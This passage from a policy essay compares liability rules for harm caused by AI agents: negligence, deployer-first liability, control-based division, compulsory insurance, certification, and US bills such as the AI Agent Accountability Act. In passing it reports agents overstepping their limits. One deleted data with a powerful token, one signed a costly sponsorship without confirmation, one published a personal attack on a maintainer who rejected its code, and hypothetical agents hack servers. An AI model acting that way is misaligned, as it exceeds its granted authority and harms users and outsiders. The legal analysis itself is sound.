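Negligence is attractive because it can apply to every company in the chain at once, and a careful company pays only for its precautions. The main dispute is about foreseeability, since a company is normally negligent only if it could have foreseen the kind of harm it caused. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites the law professor Ryan Calo's 2015 argument that the emergent behaviour of complex robots challenges rules that depend on foreseeability. Anat Lior, another legal scholar, thinks courts can deal with this by asking what was foreseeable in more general terms, since everyone can foresee that some agents will depart from their instructions even if nobody can predict the particular mistake.

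Lior has the better argument for most business agents. After the PocketOS deletion, a vendor could hardly claim that it couldn't foresee an agent misusing a powerful token. But Yao points out that her answer establishes only that somebody owed a duty of care. It doesn't help a court divide the fault between a vendor and its customer.

The cost of proof is a bigger problem. A tenant who lost $5,000 of furniture won't pay an expert $50,000 to examine a platform's code. If vendors know few tenants will sue, they have less reason to test their updates, even if a court would find them careless. A legislature could reduce this problem by requiring courts to presume carelessness when a company can't produce records it should have kept.

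### Liability for the deploying firm

A rule that makes the deploying firm, such as a landlord, pay first is the easiest for injured people to use because they know the firm's name. The firm also chose the vendor and decided what the agent could control. In theory, it can then recover the money from the vendor, so the cost should end up with whoever caused the accident.

Liability caps prevent much of this. Suppose the landlord pays the vendor $20,000 a year and can recover no more than that. If testing costs $3,000 and reduces the chance of an accident by two percentage points, it saves the vendor an expected $400 a year, so the vendor won't test. A legislature that chooses this rule would therefore have to limit such caps, at least for money a firm has paid to injured outsiders.

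Treating the agent like an employee also raises a legal difficulty. As the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains, an employer is liable in this way only if the employee has committed a legal wrong, and software with no legal duties can't commit one. A statute could make the firm liable for conduct that would be wrongful if a human employee did it, but the institute objects that such comparisons may hide important differences between people and AI systems. For example, it is hard to say what a reasonable employee would do with 6,000 refund requests in a night.

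### Dividing liability by control

Several academic proposals would have courts divide liability according to who controlled the harmful step. Yao starts with Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

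Yao compares Heyneman to a client who hires an independent contractor, because he chose the goal and the agent chose the means. A client usually isn't liable for a contractor's methods. So unless Heyneman had knowingly let the agent sign contracts, liability should fall on the company that built or deployed the agent without a spending cap or a confirmation step. If an agent instead pursues a goal that nobody gave it, Yao would hold the developer strictly liable for a design defect.

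Yao also proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard of care for developers. To meet it, an agent must:

- describe any high-risk action and get confirmation before taking it
- show its sources and its uncertainty when people may rely on its advice
- check during long tasks that it is still pursuing the user's goal
- keep records that nobody can alter unnoticed

The framework is attractive because a court can look for these features without judging the model's outputs. If the records are missing, the court could hold that against whichever company controlled the logging. A user who knowingly switches on an autonomous mode would bear more of the fault, but the developer would still have to build in limits on actions with serious legal consequences. Yao concedes that users may come to confirm everything out of habit, and that nobody has yet compared the framework with real court decisions.

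The comparison with contractors works less well for a business that buys a platform. Under the control test, a firm that dictates how the work is done looks like an employer and bears more liability than one that only states the goal. A retailer that writes detailed refund rules could face more liability than one that just tells its agent to "handle refunds". A legislature should judge a company by the control it could reasonably have used, so that no firm gains by leaving its agent unsupervised.

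*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) divides responsibility among the parties when an agent operates a user's account on someone else's website. It assigns each risk to whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control it, which is close to Shavell's principle.

| Party | What it answers for |
|---|---|
| Agent provider | Actions outside the user's permission, privacy breaches by the agent, missing logs |
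| Website hosting the account | Careless login security, arbitrary blocking of certified agents |
| Account holder | Fraudulent instructions, knowingly overriding required warnings |
| Certifier | Grossly negligent or corrupt reviews |

This is a sensible list, although Zhang and Xu say that their economic model doesn't lead to a unique liability rule. They also treat the agent provider as a single party. If the retailer's refund agent changed a delivery address on a courier's website without permission, the table would point to the agent provider, but the retailer, the platform vendor and the model developer could still argue about which of them is the provider.

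Mukherjee and Chang address a different gap, in laws that require intent. They would let courts treat an agent's pursuit of a goal as evidence of intent by the people behind it, its predictions as evidence of their foresight, and its safety design as evidence of their standard of care. The court would then work out how developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users each contributed. This could help organise a complicated case. But an agent's persistent attempts to break into a server are weak evidence that any manager wanted the break-in, so the method seems safer for dividing compensation than for convicting anyone.

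Dividing liability by control fits the heating example best because each company pays for its own carelessness, but it is also the most expensive rule to apply. Injured people shouldn't have to wait while the companies' shares are decided, so the companies should be jointly and severally liable to them, meaning that an injured person can recover the full amount from any one company.

### Compulsory insurance and certification

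None of these rules works well if the liable company can't pay. Suppose the heating vendor has only $100,000. Testing would then save it an expected $2,000 a year, less than the $3,000 it costs, so the vendor wouldn't test. A vendor with $10 million could be in the same position if one faulty update flooded 100 buildings, because it would have only $100,000 for each.

Compulsory insurance would pay the tenants. It would also make the vendor more careful if the insurer charged at least $3,000 less for tested updates. If the insurer can't tell whether the vendor tests, the premium is the same either way and the vendor saves money by not testing. Yao suggests lower premiums for agents that meet the "Reasonable Agent" standard. Lior sees insurance and liability as complements, with insurance spreading the risk and liability law shaping companies' behaviour. A legislature would first have to make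 sure enough insurers offer suitable cover, since some have been excluding AI from ordinary policies.

Certification can catch a bad agent before it harms anyone. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes a US Senate bill, S. 5051, under which a certified agent would be presumed compliant unless someone showed otherwise. The firm says the bill leaves open the question of liability for an agent's unauthorised or mistaken actions. Zhang and Xu propose that websites should not be able to refuse a certified agent merely because it is automated. In 13 of 14 variants of their simulations, certification did better than leaving the decision entirely to the website or to the user. However, they chose the parameters to illustrate their argument and did not estimate them from real markets.

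They also warn that certification can be too lax, too strict for new companies to afford, captured by the firms it is meant to check, or out of date. The last risk is serious for agents because vendors update them often. A certificate should therefore count as evidence of care but not protect the vendor from liability.

### The bills in Congress

Three American proposals would change who pays.

| Proposal | Who would be liable, and for what | Position of a platform vendor | Stage |
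|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley and Murphy) | Operators and developers, for hacking by agents | Depends on whether "developer" includes companies that build agents on others' models | Announced 1 October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Developers, whom third parties could sue more easily | Depends on the definition of "developer" | Proposal made public 7 October 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act (Durbin and Hawley) | Developers, for defective AI products; deployers, for misuse or unauthorised changes | Probably a developer | Proposed in 2025 |

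The Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes the bill from senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, which would amend the main US hacking law. Under the bill, an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Both would face civil and criminal liability, and Murphy said executives could go to prison.

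Suppose the retailer's refund agent breaks into a courier's system. The retailer, as operator, would probably escape liability because it didn't know the agent would do this. The model developer could hardly deny knowing that a leading model can hack, so its defense would depend on its safeguards. The vendor would also have to defend its safeguards if it counts as a developer. If it counts as neither developer nor operator, the bill wouldn't cover it, even though it supplied the agent's permissions and approval steps. A legislator should therefore seek a definition that covers platforms.

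The bill would help with the problem that nobody intended the hack. But "should have known" is a standard of carelessness, and sending people to prison for carelessness needs a stronger justification than making their company pay. The bill also covers only hacking, so it wouldn't apply to wrong refunds, burst pipes or unfair hiring decisions. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes the bill as introduced, while Hawley's release, which Targeted News Service carried, only announces it.

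Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would help outsiders sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Outsiders are the right people to help because they have no contract to rely on. But if the act eased claims only against model developers, tenants would gain little when the platform caused the accident.

The AI LEAD Act is closer to ordinary product liability. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) lists claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and strict liability. The bill's definition of an AI system includes software built into larger systems, so an agent platform would probably qualify. A deployer could ask the court to dismiss the claim against it if the developer is available and solvent. Dismissal would spare small firms a lawsuit over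 a developer's defect. If dismissal also released a landlord who ignored a temperature alarm, it would produce the $13,000 result in the heating example, where only the vendor takes care.

The bill would apply to lawsuits filed after it becomes law, even if the harm happened earlier, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. That would help people already injured, but it can't change how carefully anyone acted before the law passed. All three proposals will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them by early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

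### The case for keeping existing law

The Trump administration holds that existing liability law works better than new rules. Many Republicans also fear that regulation would help China catch up. Ohm told the senators that the common law is "flexible and adaptable enough" to apply old principles to new situations, which is a good argument for relying on existing law. He named state injury law and the FTC's ban on unfair and deceptive practices as possible routes. But he also said that hacking law could be of limited use because it requires proof of intent, and he wanted strict liability for developers as well.

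The administration is right that courts don't need a new statute to hold a careless landlord or vendor liable. Judges can also adjust as agents change, whereas a definition Congress writes in 2026 may be out of date by 2028. Existing law is weaker when the evidence is in the companies' hands, when the law requires intent, or when nobody can pay. The White House's voluntary accord with AI companies, which Trump called "morally binding" according to Roll Call, doesn't fill these gaps because a flooded tenant can't sue to enforce it.

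### Open-weight models, small firms and companies that can't pay

The rules differ most in these three situations.

| Rule | Open-weight model | Small deploying firm | Company that can't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for developers | Developer can't repair or switch off the copies | Protects the firm, but may make it careless | Fails if the developer is insolvent or out of reach |
| Negligence | Can reach whoever removed the safeguards | Firm pays only if it was careless | Injured person may win and collect nothing |
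| Deploying firm pays first | Usually gives the injured person someone to sue | One accident could bankrupt the firm | Often fails |
| Liability by control | Moves liability to whoever runs or changes the model | Smaller share if the vendor fixed most settings | Works if another liable company must pay the whole loss |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurance has to follow the user | Premiums may be high | Pays up to the policy limit |

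An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer may earn nothing from a particular user and can't stop that user from removing the model's safety limits. Strict liability for any harm that follows could discourage companies from releasing such models, which would also deprive careful users of them. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary describes a requirement that foreign developers name a US agent who can receive lawsuits. This might help against a company that sells access in the US, but it can't recall copies that Americans have already downloaded.

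Liability by control fits best here. In February 2026, a software maintainer rejected a code contribution from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack on him. Yao writes that the agent ran on a setup like OpenClaw, which people host themselves, and that its operator reportedly hadn't read the post before publication. The operator was best placed to require a review. That operator later came forward, but others may stay hidden, and no liability rule helps an injured person who can't find anyone to sue. By contrast, a business that sells an agent built on an open model should be liable for the model's defects, as the EU's new directive provides.

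Small firms need some protection from liability, but not a complete exemption. A corner shop can't inspect an AI model, but it can deny its agent access to the bank account. If a landlord has only $100,000 to lose, a $5,000 alarm that reduces the chance of an accident by 1.6 percentage points saves the landlord an expected $1,600, so liability alone won't persuade them to buy it. Requiring the alarm, or making it a condition of the landlord's insurance, might be more effective.

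A combination of rules therefore looks better than any single rule. The *AI Liability Report* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also calls for research into combining approaches. When outsiders suffer injury or property damage, vendors and model developers could be strictly liable for defects in what they each supply, and deploying firms could be liable for their own carelessness. Anyone harmed could collect the full amount from any liable company, and a liability cap would not limit what that company then recovers from the others. There is less reason to legislate for losses like the retailer's €1.2 million, because the retailer and the vendor can allocate them by contract, though a small buyer may get poor terms.

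Insurance should be compulsory only for agents that could cause outsiders more harm than the company could pay for. In the heating example, requiring $150,000 of cover would be just enough to make it worthwhile for the vendor to spend $3,000 on testing, if the insurer priced the risk accurately. But paying the tenants in full would take $500,000.
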